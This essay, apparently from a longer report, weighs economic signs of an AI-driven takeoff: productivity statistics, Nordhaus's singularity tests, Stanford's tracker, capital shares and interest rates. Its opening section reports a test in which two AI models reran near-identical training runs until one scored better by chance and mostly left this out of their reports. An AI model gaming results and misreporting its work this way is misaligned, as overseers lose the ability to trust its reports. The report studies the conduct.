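*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an independent test by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a training method recently invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent something equally good. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and full responsibility for the project, from the first idea to the written report.

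Neither model's method came close to matching the human one. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training and excluding gains that did not come from the method itself. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports mostly omitted this. A company that used such agents would still need people to check every result.

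Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training, but they also failed to match it. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble implementing a known idea as well as thinking of a new one, which suggests that research engineers are harder to replace than AI's coding ability implies. However, the test covers only one invention, and companies may have better unreleased models. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done.

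Researchers' own forecasts offer a second check. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected AI to progress from helping with code to doing research on its own. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be the harder part. Epoch AI's test suggests they may have underestimated how hard it is to carry ideas out.

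The researchers' milestones are mostly about what AI can do. Coding ability came up eight times, and demonstrations of independent research five times. One researcher suggested watching for an AI that trains a small model almost unaided. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar, carrying out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. A stricter milestone was an AI that proposes a new training method and shows that it works on a large model. Epoch AI tested a smaller version of this, and the models failed.

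Only a few answers concerned the labour market. Several researchers said that automation will have arrived when companies no longer need researchers. That sign is easy to recognise but comes far too late to be a warning. Another researcher thought that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that were generally true today, companies would stop hiring and spend the money on compute until the advantage disappeared. Instead, they are adding staff rapidly, which suggests that an extra researcher is still worth the salary.

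The answers can't be treated as a survey of the profession, because the interviewers invited 182 people and those who accepted may have had a particular interest in the subject. Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

### Other causes of the same changes

Funding can raise or lower hiring regardless of what a company's models can do. A company that has just raised billions of dollars will usually recruit, and one that fails to raise money will stop. The price of compute can also distort the wage share. If Anthropic had paid 38% more for the same research compute, in line with the rise in H100 rents up to March 2026, its wage share would have fallen from 41% to 34% with no change in how it did research.

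Share-based pay makes researchers' pay hard to interpret. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is only 40% of a researcher's total pay. If the rest is in shares and the share price triples, total pay rises 2.2-fold without anyone getting a raise. Part of the rise in researchers' pay may therefore reflect investors' hopes for AI, which share prices already show. Advertised salaries leave out the shares.

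Poaching can raise pay without increasing the total number of researchers. A company that hires a rival's researcher also gains that person's knowledge of unpublished methods, and the rival may respond by raising pay for everyone it wants to keep. Offers to people outside the leading companies are better evidence that the industry needs more research labour.

Secrecy affects both hiring and the data about it. A company that fears leaks may give fewer people access to its best work, so its research team could stop growing before AI can replace anyone. It may also fill senior posts without advertising them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that companies might understate how much research they have automated if they expect governments to intervene. Public career profiles provide a partial check on headcount but little information about what people do.

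A convincing sign would be a well-funded company whose research staff stopped growing for a year while it used several times as much compute to run AI agents and its models improved at least as fast as before. If several rivals did this at once, poaching or a change of strategy at one company could not explain it. This sign could still miss the most important moment, when AI takes over the last essential task that people do, such as setting the direction of research. That could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing headcount or the wage share.

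## Reading productivity statistics

AI that speeds up or automates work lets a firm produce more per hour worked by its staff. Labour productivity should therefore rise in any industry where firms use AI well. This makes it a broader sign than the price of translation or the pay of AI researchers, but a later one. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* likewise classes total factor productivity as a lagging sign.

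### How the official figure works

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures labour productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. Its headline series covers the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms, government, non-profit organisations and households, and made up about 76% of American GDP in 2025. Hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers. The agency subtracts paid leave, adds off-the-clock work and uses a household survey for the self-employed, according to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

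The headline figure is growth since the previous quarter, compounded as though it would continue for a year:

annual rate = (P₁/P₀)⁴ − 1

where P₀ and P₁ are productivity in the earlier and later quarter. In the third quarter of 2026 productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, with output up 3.7% and hours up 0.1%, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The actual rise over the three months was about 0.9%.

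Compounding magnifies errors too. If the estimate of output is 0.25% too high, the annual rate will be one percentage point too high. Revisions of nearly one percentage point are common. The agency first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4% and has since raised its estimate to 2.1%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that productivity rose only 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. The yearly rate is steadier than the quarterly rate because a sale that falls in September instead of October has little effect on it. The two rates can move in opposite directions. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the quarterly rate rose from 0.8% to 3.6%, while the yearly rate fell from 2.9% to 2.1% because two very strong quarters in 2025 had dropped out of the comparison.

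Yearly figures also change after publication. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* gave productivity growth of 1.9% for the year to the third quarter of 2025. The figure is now 2.5%, because the bureau had overestimated hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Its estimates of output did not change.

The latest yearly figure matches the average since 1947 and looks strong only compared with the 2010s. The figure for 1995–2004, when computers and the internet spread through American business, comes from Syverson (2026).

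| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
| 1995–2004 | Nearly 3.0% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

### What each kind of takeoff would do to productivity

AI research could speed itself up without visibly affecting US productivity statistics, because AI companies employ a tiny share of American workers and record no sale when they use their own models.

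Explosive growth in the AI sector would show up slowly in national productivity statistics. Suppose the sector makes up 1% of American output and doubles every year at constant prices, with few extra staff. It would add about one percentage point to productivity growth in the first year, two in the second and four in the third. Productivity growth would resemble that of the late 1990s in the first year and would not be unprecedented in the modern record until the third.

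A change of pace in the whole economy would be much easier to see. The threshold suggested earlier was 9% annual growth for two years. American hours worked have grown only 0.4% a year since late 2019, so nearly all of that growth would have to come from productivity. Even the 3.6% quarter is far below this, and even further below the 45% a year that the White House cites from a 2001 model in which AI can do every human task.

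### How many strong quarters would mean something

From the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, the quarterly productivity growth rates were 0.2, 3.7, 3.7, 1.4, −0.9, 4.2, 5.2, 1.6, 0.8, 2.1 and 3.6%. Five of the eleven were 3.6% or higher, so the latest rate is not unusual.

The standard deviation of these rates, a measure of their usual variation, is about 1.9 percentage points. If quarters vary independently, an average over n quarters has a standard error of 1.9/√n. An observer who wants that average to stand two standard errors above the long-run 2.1% needs

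n = [2 × 1.9 / (g − 2.1)]²

quarters, where g is average growth over the period in percent.

| Average growth | Comparison | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | The boom of 1995–2004 | 18 |
| 3.6% | The third quarter of 2026, sustained | 7 |
| 5.0% | Faster than any past boom | 2 |
| 9.0% | The threshold for the whole economy | 1 |

An ordinary technology boom would therefore take more than four years to confirm, but a takeoff that had reached the whole economy would be visible in the productivity statistics almost at once. Because the revisions are large, it would still be worth waiting for a second quarter of data.

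Eleven quarters are a small sample, and they include no recession. Productivity jumped early in the pandemic and then fell back, and Syverson thinks this swing was mostly spurious. When restaurants lay off staff, for example, average output per hour across the economy rises because the jobs that remain are, on average, more productive. But weak quarters tend to offset strong ones, so averages may settle faster than the formula assumes. Year-over-year growth has stayed between 2.0% and 3.3% since the start of 2024.

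The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the probability that the economy is now in a long period of high productivity growth. Its statistical model assumes that the economy switches between long periods of high and low growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the estimated probability was 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on total factor productivity, which excludes the effect of giving workers more equipment.

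The economists also reran the model with data ending in 1997, when the 1990s boom was already under way. Both probabilities were rising and labour productivity again gave the stronger signal, but neither was conclusive. The present figures are therefore compatible with the start of a boom, but many false starts could look the same. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker applies its own statistical test to productivity, but it uses the same noisy data.

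### From a saving on one task to the whole economy

How much should AI raise productivity? Economists often start from a rule based on the work of Charles Hulten:

gain for the economy ≈ saving on each task × the task's share of costs

Suppose AI cuts the cost of certain tasks by 30%, and those tasks make up 5% of all costs. AI then saves $1.50 of every $100 the economy spends on production, a gain of 1.5%. If firms take ten years to adopt the technology, growth is about 0.15 percentage points higher in each of those years and then returns to normal. Given the usual quarterly variation, it would take about 160 years of data to detect a difference that small.

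The rule also shows how far ordinary automation is from a takeoff. To lift growth from 2.1% to 9%, AI would have to save another 30% every year on tasks that make up about 23% of costs.

Forecasts differ widely because economists disagree about both numbers in the rule. The estimates the White House lists for the American economy range from Acemoglu's, a 0.9–1.6% gain in GDP over ten years, to a 20–45% gain in a study that assumes AI will affect every sector. The White House argues that AI investment in early 2025 was already large enough to rule out the lowest estimates. But building data centres adds to GDP before it makes anyone more productive, so it cannot settle whether those estimates are too low.

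The rule works best for small changes. If tasks worth 5% of costs became free, the rule would give a gain of about 5%, but firms might find many new uses for those tasks and gain more. The rule also leaves out new products and faster research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. They argue that a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely and leads to many further inventions, has longer-lasting effects. A takeoff depends on the gains from AI's effect on innovation, which they call a crucial open question.

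### From code to finished products

A large gain on one task can shrink before it reaches customers. In programming, for example, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A programmer also has to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. If writing code takes a share c of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the number of releases multiplies by

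1 / (1 − c + c/2.8)

This gives a 30% rise when c is about 0.36, so the two results are consistent if coding was a little over a third of the job and AI left the rest unchanged. The true share could be higher, since 180% was the largest effect, not the typical one. The downloads are a separate problem, because they suggest that much of the extra software found few new users.

Another 2026 study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence that the extra code was not simply bad. But the target gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes. The study also measured output at the code-change stage, well before the stage where gains shrank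 in the other study.

National accounts may miss part of the gain that remains. They value software that a firm writes for its own use by what it cost to write, so if programmers write twice as much for the same pay, the software's total dollar value doesn't change. The extra software would count as extra real output only if the price index were accurate. The research organisation RAND describes similar difficulties in measuring quality improvements and services in general.

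The pattern extends beyond software. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) found substantial gains on some tasks but a minimal effect on the whole economy, which it described as natural while few firms used AI. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that the quality of work can fall when people rely on AI for tasks it does badly. Even a sound test of AI on a single task is therefore a poor basis for predicting national productivity.

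### Why the gains may arrive late

In what Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the "productivity J-curve", a new technology first seems to lower productivity and later seems to raise it by more than it really does. The cause is investment that accountants don't record as investment, such as training staff or redesigning procedures.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day, and it moves ten of them to redesign its procedures around AI. Output falls to 90 units a day, so measured productivity drops 10%, even though the ten are doing valuable work. When they finish, all 100 return to production and make 110 units a day. Measured productivity jumps 22%, from 0.9 to 1.1 units per employee, although the firm is only 10% more productive than when it started.

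For total factor productivity in the whole economy, the error is roughly

true growth − measured growth ≈ (i × gᵢ) − (k × gₖ)

Here i is unrecorded investment as a share of output, and gᵢ is the growth rate of that investment. The share of income earned by the resulting unrecorded capital is k, and gₖ is the growth rate of that capital. Early on, investment might be 2% of output and growing 50% a year, while the capital earns 1% of income and grows 30% a year. Official figures would then understate growth by 0.7 percentage points. Later, investment might be 4% of output and growing 5% a year, while the capital earns 6% of income and grows 12% a year. Official figures would then overstate growth by about 0.5 points.

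Syverson reports that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade and accumulate to more than 10%. Slow productivity growth is therefore weak evidence that AI is having no effect, but it isn't evidence that AI is having one, since growth would also be slow if AI were useless. Records of the time and money firms spend on reorganisation would help distinguish the two cases. Bontadini and colleagues found signs that most businesses have not yet made these investments. If so, most of the dip may be still to come.

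Electricity is the classic precedent for a long delay between a technology's introduction and its large productivity gains. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many owners at first used one large motor to drive the shafts and belts that a steam engine had driven. The economic historian Paul David showed that the large gains came in the 1920s, after firms built factories in which each machine had its own motor.

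Computers followed a similar pattern. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom did not begin until 1995. The White House notes that many of the gains of the 1990s came from technology investments in the 1970s and 1980s.

AI could spread faster than either. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster early uptake than that of personal computers or the internet. AI runs on phones, computers and networks that people already own, whereas factories needed wiring before they could use electricity. It can also do some of the reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects it to a firm's records. Anthropic's rapid shift to automated research also shows how quickly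 a willing firm can change the way it works.

But Anthropic builds the technology and has few old procedures to replace. Using a chatbot is also much easier than redesigning a business around one. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Frequent new models may even slow firms down, because a firm that expects a much better system within six months has reason to put off an expensive redesign. A delay of several years therefore seems more likely than one of several decades.

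### What raised productivity in 2025 and 2026

The timing suggests that something other than AI started the improvement. Productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Syverson points out that AI investment was still small then, and that Americans had begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also conclude that the pickup mostly predates generative AI and AI's effect on national productivity is still small.

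Investment explains a large part of recent productivity growth. Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*, a blog post on the official figures, attributes 0.9 percentage points of the 2.2% growth in 2025 to more capital per hour, 0.8 to total factor productivity and 0.4 to a more skilled workforce, with the remainder due to rounding. The contribution from total factor productivity fell by almost half, from 1.5 points in 2024. It should have risen as more firms adopted AI if AI were already making them much more efficient.

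Productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle. When demand is strong, a shop serves more customers with the same staff, and productivity rises without any new technology. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports on Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. Gains from heavier use normally disappear when demand weakens, so a slowdown would help show how much of the improvement is permanent.

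Some of the gain comes from people changing industries. Economists at the bank BMO note that many workers left restaurants, shops and personal services for more productive industries during and after the pandemic. Suppose average output is $80 an hour, and 1% of all hours move from an industry that produces $50 an hour to one that produces $100. National productivity rises by about 0.6% even if neither industry improves. This source of growth lasts only as long as people keep moving.

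Weak hiring is the most common explanation in the news for productivity growth, but it explains only why hours worked barely rose, not how firms produced more without adding many hours. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the economy grew 2.2% in 2025 while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), one economist attributes the slow growth in hours to slow growth in the labour force. Another thinks the frozen job market may be holding productivity back, because fewer people are moving to jobs that suit them better.

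AI could be part of the answer. Over the latest year, employment grew one percentage point more slowly in the occupations highly exposed to AI than in the least exposed. If the highly exposed occupations supply a third of all hours, and AI did all the work that the additional workers would have done, that would add about 0.3 points to productivity growth. This is probably an upper limit, since some of the difference in employment growth has other causes.

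Differences between industries provide the best evidence that AI is raising productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity in the information sector, one of the heaviest users of AI, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) shows that managers also increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although they have a reason to make their AI spending look worthwhile.

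Comparisons across all industries are less clear. Syverson finds that sectors that use more AI have tended to increase their contributions to national productivity growth more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakens it the most, because its productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers use AI. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, but there is no good reason to exclude it.

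*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, Kansas City Fed, 2026) similarly weights each industry's productivity growth by its share of the economy. It finds that a few industries account for most of the gains since late 2022. Industries that use more AI have grown faster, but AI use explains little of the national improvement. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) does find in its main model that AI raises productivity. It estimates the effect indirectly because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI.

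AI is therefore probably adding a little to American productivity, mainly in industries that already produce software and information. If it were transforming the whole economy, the gains would spread to many more industries and total factor productivity would grow faster too. In a July note, economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) looked at data on output and jobs and saw only limited signs of such a change.

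## Testing output growth, income shares and the capital stock

Rising productivity doesn't show whether machines have begun to produce goods and services without workers. If they had, the owners of capital would receive a growing share of income, and computers and software would make up a growing share of the capital stock. The economist William Nordhaus used these predictions to test for an "economic singularity", a point after which information technology makes growth rise rapidly. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015), he concluded that it was not near. He replaced two of the six tests in a revision (Nordhaus, 2017) and reached the same conclusion in the published article (Nordhaus, 2021). All six tests lag behind AI capability, but income shares should start to change before total output does.

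### Why substitution decides the outcome

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, yet economic growth did not take off. Nordhaus argues that this is because people still need goods such as food, and production still needs labour, energy and materials. Cheaper information transforms the economy only if it can replace these other goods and inputs.

Consumers could also replace some other goods with information. Suppose they buy only information and handicrafts, and information keeps getting cheaper. If they are unwilling to give up handicrafts, most of their spending eventually goes to handicrafts, and growth slows to the pace at which handicrafts improve. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of American consumer spending going back to 1929 and found a weak shift toward the slower-improving ones, which lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even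 if spending shifted the other way, growth could rise only to the pace of the fastest-improving sector.

Substitution in production has no such limit. In Nordhaus's model, output depends on labour, L, and on effective capital, AK, where K is the stock of information capital and A is how much each unit can do. The ratio of capital income to wages follows the same rule as the ratio of compute spending to researchers' wages:

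income from capital ÷ wages ∝ (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If σ is below 1, better machines reduce capital's share, and growth eventually slows to that of the workforce. If σ is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%, but it can take a long time. Suppose capital starts with a third of income. To reach 80%, its income must rise eightfold relative to wages. With σ at 1.25, that requires about 33,000 times as much effective capital per worker, which takes 74 years at 15% growth a year. With σ at 2 it requires only 64 times as much, which takes 30 years.

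Once capital earns nearly all income, output is roughly proportional to effective capital, and

growth of output = h + s × (Y/K) − δ

where h is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that people invest and δ is depreciation. Each unit of capital produces more every year, so Y/K rises at the rate h and growth keeps accelerating. Take h = 10%, s = 20% and Y/K = 0.5, and leave out depreciation. Output then grows 20% a year, rising to 37% ten years later and 84% ten years after that. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this model. The acceleration comes from the production loop and not from faster research.

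In Nordhaus's simulation, with σ at 1.25 and h at 10%, growth goes off the chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising 200% a year, although workers receive almost none of total income. Rapidly rising wages would therefore not be evidence against a singularity.

### The six tests

The results below come mostly from the 2017 version. The figures for information capital are the sum of two rows in the 2015 version, one for information equipment and one for intellectual property such as software and research.

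| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
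| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | From about 9% in 1990 to 10% in 2012 | Positive |
| Official figures miss a surge in productivity | No broad acceleration in industries that use information technology | Negative |

The 2015 version had two other tests instead of the elasticity and missing-productivity tests, and both were negative. The price of capital goods was falling more slowly relative to wages than in the 1990s, and real wage growth had slowed from 2.0% a year to 1.1%.

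The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour matters most and is the hardest to measure. For American business between 1948 and 2014, Nordhaus estimates it at 1.08 if he assumes that technology improves capital and labour equally, but at 0.66 if he lets technology steadily favour one of them. His model leads to a singularity under the first assumption and to stagnation under the second, and it is impossible to tell from the data which assumption is right.

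If statisticians underestimated how much computers had improved, airlines that used those computers would seem to produce more from the same inputs, so the improvement would show up in the airlines' measured productivity. The test for missing productivity therefore covers only what consumers buy directly, where improvements could stay hidden. Nordhaus puts these purchases at about 2.5% of GDP and supposes that official figures understate their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year. He gives the resulting economy-wide error as 0.025 points a year, but 2.5% of 10 is 0.25. An error that size would matter when total factor productivity grows only 1% a year, but it would be far too small to hide a singularity.

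Nordhaus defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital's share of income reaches 80%. If the recent trend continues in a straight line, capital's share will reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

This projection is much weaker than the tests because it assumes that machines will keep replacing people at the pace of the early 2000s, before modern AI existed. Nordhaus uses an aircraft's crew to explain why that pace might change. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles labour productivity, but cutting it from one to none makes productivity infinite. If AI raised σ from 1.25 to 2, the wait in the example above would fall from 74 years to 30. His results are good evidence that no singularity was under way by 2014, but they are little help in predicting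 how soon one could start.

### Stanford's tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes an updated set of tests, the Transformation Tracker (originally called the Takeoff Tracker). It follows 12 American indicators and keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital.

The lab dropped the elasticity because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It dropped missing productivity because nobody regularly publishes data on it, but the lab plans to add its own measure. It left out the ratio of capital to output because it is theoretically unclear which way the ratio should move.

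Suppose machines that cost $300 produce $100 of output a year, a capital-to-output ratio of 3. A new generation does twice as much work for the same price. If workers are still the bottleneck, output might rise only to $110. An agency that values machines by the work they can do would record $600 of capital, and the ratio would rise to about 5.5. If the new machines need no workers, $300 of machines produces $200 of output, and the ratio, with machines valued at cost, falls to 1.5. The ratio could therefore rise early in a transformation, while firms install machines that cannot yet do everything, and fall later. It also depends on whether capital is measured by what machines cost or by what they can do, and Nordhaus's prediction of a rising ratio uses the second measure.

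The grades below are from 1 July 2026.

| Indicator | Grade | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not decisively |
| Capital share | Strong | Long rise continues |
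| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any sector | Neutral | Flat, below an earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back to its level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic and rising |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Long rise continues |
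| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral | Near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) graded seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong in May. The real interest rate, which should rise if people expect much faster growth, has since moved from neutral to mild. No measure of output or productivity has changed grade.

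### How old trends earn a strong grade

To grade an indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the series tends to stray from that line and for how long. It then simulates many histories with the same behaviour and fits a new trend to each, to account for uncertainty about the original line. Each simulation continues past 2019, fluctuating around the trend's 2010 level instead of following its slope.

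Finally, the lab compares the latest one-year average with the simulated averages. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile contradicts a transformation, and one between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

Comparing a series with its 2010 level instead of its earlier trend can produce a strong grade even when the trend hasn't changed. Suppose a share was 40% in 2010, rises 0.4 percentage points a year and usually varies by about 2 points around its trend. In 2026 it would be 46.4%, exactly on trend, so a comparison with the trend would be neutral. But the tracker would grade it strong, because it is 6.4 points above its 2010 level, more than three times its usual variation.

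The Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose this baseline so that a falling series has to climb back to a higher level before it counts as evidence. Information equipment's share of business equipment, for example, fell from 2000 to 2015. If the lab had extended that downward trend, even a partial recovery could have looked like a sign of transformation. The lab also treats a rising trend that persists as evidence in itself. That is reasonable for judging where the economy is heading, because capital's share must pass through 50% and 60% on its way to 100%, and automation could take it there gradually.

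It is less useful for judging whether a takeoff has begun, since a takeoff requires a change of pace. Capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus first published his tests, seven years before ChatGPT's release. An observer should therefore grade each series again, this time against an extension of its past trend. Both strong readings would probably become neutral, because the lab describes each as continuing a historical rise.

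The overall count of grades needs the same caution. Six of the 12 indicators received a mild or strong grade in July. If 12 independent series wandered around their 2010 levels, six or more would receive such grades only about 2% of the time, which suggests that something has changed since 2010. But several of the indicators overlap, so they do not provide 12 separate pieces of evidence, and trends that were already rising before modern AI account for part of the result.

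Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Nordhaus warns that housing and measurement errors may explain much of the earlier increase. His measure also counts the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment as capital income. Suppose a data centre earns $100 after paying for electricity, spends $10 on wages and loses $60 as its chips age. Capital's share is 90% of the $100, but only 75% of the $40 that remains after depreciation. The measured share could therefore overstate how much owners gain from a boom in short-lived chips.

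### Capital's share along the supply chain

A factory with hardly any workers may still depend on suppliers who employ many. The network-adjusted capital share accounts for this by measuring how much of each dollar spent on a product becomes income for owners of capital across its whole supply chain.

| Firm | Sales | Spent on supplies | Wages | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server maker | $100 | $60 | $4 | $36 |
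| Chipmaker | $60 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| Materials supplier | $20 | $0 | $12 | $8 |
| Whole chain | | | $26 | $74 |

The server maker divides $40 between workers and owners, and 90% of it goes to owners. For the whole chain the figure is only 74%, because the suppliers employ more people. For a product i with many suppliers, the calculation is

nᵢ = kᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼnⱼ

where n is the network-adjusted share, kᵢ is the capital income that the maker keeps from each dollar of sales, and aᵢⱼ is the amount it spends on supplies from industry j.

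At 74%, making ten times as many servers by the same methods takes ten times as many workers, whereas at 100% the chain needs no paid labour. If the product is a machine that helps make more machines, such as a robot, production can then expand without a larger workforce.

The lab tracks this share for electronics and for the sector where it is highest, because such a loop could begin in one industry while the national figures hardly moved. Neither share is rising, which is better evidence against a production loop than normal output growth, since the share should change first. But the data cover only the United States, and many AI chips are made abroad. Electronics also includes many products that have little to do with AI.

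A rise in capital's share would need checking too, because higher profits can cause one without any automation. If a shortage doubled the server's price from $100 to $200 while wages stayed at $26, capital's share would rise from 74% to 87%, even though each server took as much labour to make as before. An observer should therefore also count the hours of work needed to produce each unit of computing power.

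### The lesson of land

The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for an economy escaping the limit set by an input it could not expand, in this case land. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) estimate a model of the British economy over several centuries. Until 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, which left more land per person. Productivity improved considerably over the next two centuries, but land still held growth back. Wages rose more in the 60 years from about 1800 than in the previous 200.

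Land rents stayed nearly flat after 1750, even though population and capital grew quickly. In the old economy, that growth would have made land scarcer and rents much higher, so production must have come to depend less on land. Steam power is the most likely reason, since coal takes far less land to produce than firewood or fodder for horses. Fernihough and O'Rourke found in 2020 that being near a coalfield explained much of the growth of European cities, but only after 1750.

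Today the input that firms cannot quickly expand is labour. By analogy, growth could take off if AI came to produce most of what the economy makes and its supply chain needed very few people. Many researchers measure how fast the AI sector is growing, but no one seems to have published a careful estimate of how much labour its whole supply chain uses. Korinek and McKelvey's rough estimate for labour in 2025 is $11 billion, about 4% of the value of the AI services and models produced that year, but it excludes the people who make chips, build data centres and run power plants.

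Including people who work for suppliers could change the estimate of labour's share. Suppose $100 of AI services pays for $50 of servers, $20 of construction, $10 of electricity and $10 of the AI company's own wages, with $10 left as profit. If labour receives 26% of the spending on servers, 60% of the spending on construction and 30% of the spending on electricity, its total income is $13 + $12 + $3 + $10, or $38. Labour then receives almost as much from construction as from servers, although construction costs less than half as much, so construction robots might matter as much as automated chip factories.

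Labour's share also limits how large the sector could become. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, and workers receive about two thirds of it. If every worker joined AI's supply chain at today's pay and with today's methods, a chain with a 38% labour share could produce about $175 trillion a year, less than twice world output. With a 4% labour share, the limit would be nearly $1,700 trillion. A falling labour share would therefore allow much more growth long before the sector came close to either limit.

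Researchers could estimate this share from today's accounts, one industry at a time, without predicting what AI will be able to do. The analogy with land is less exact than the arithmetic, though, because farmland had a few main uses and coal replaced several of them at once, whereas people do thousands of different jobs. Even if AI's own supply chain needed almost no workers, customers might spend much of their new income on health care and other services where people remain the bottleneck.

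## Reading interest rates and share prices

Asset prices could change before any other sign appears, because buyers pay today for what they expect an asset to earn over many years. Capital spending also reflects expectations, but a company needs months to plan a data centre, while a bond price can change within seconds of news. If enough investors came to expect a takeoff in the 2030s, long-term interest rates could move years before it arrived. The warning would depend on the quality of investors' information. A breakthrough that an AI company kept secret would not affect prices until someone who knew about it, or guessed, traded on it.

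### The interest rate formula

Growth affects interest rates through people's decisions about saving. Someone who saves an extra dollar gives up a dollar of spending now and gets 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting expected inflation). People keep saving until the two are worth the same to them:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − δ) × E[u′(C₁)]

Here u′(C) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who spends C, ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and E is the average over possible futures. An extra dollar matters less to richer people. Suppose its value falls by γ% when spending rises by 1%. If growth in spending averages g and has variance v, the real interest rate is roughly

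r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

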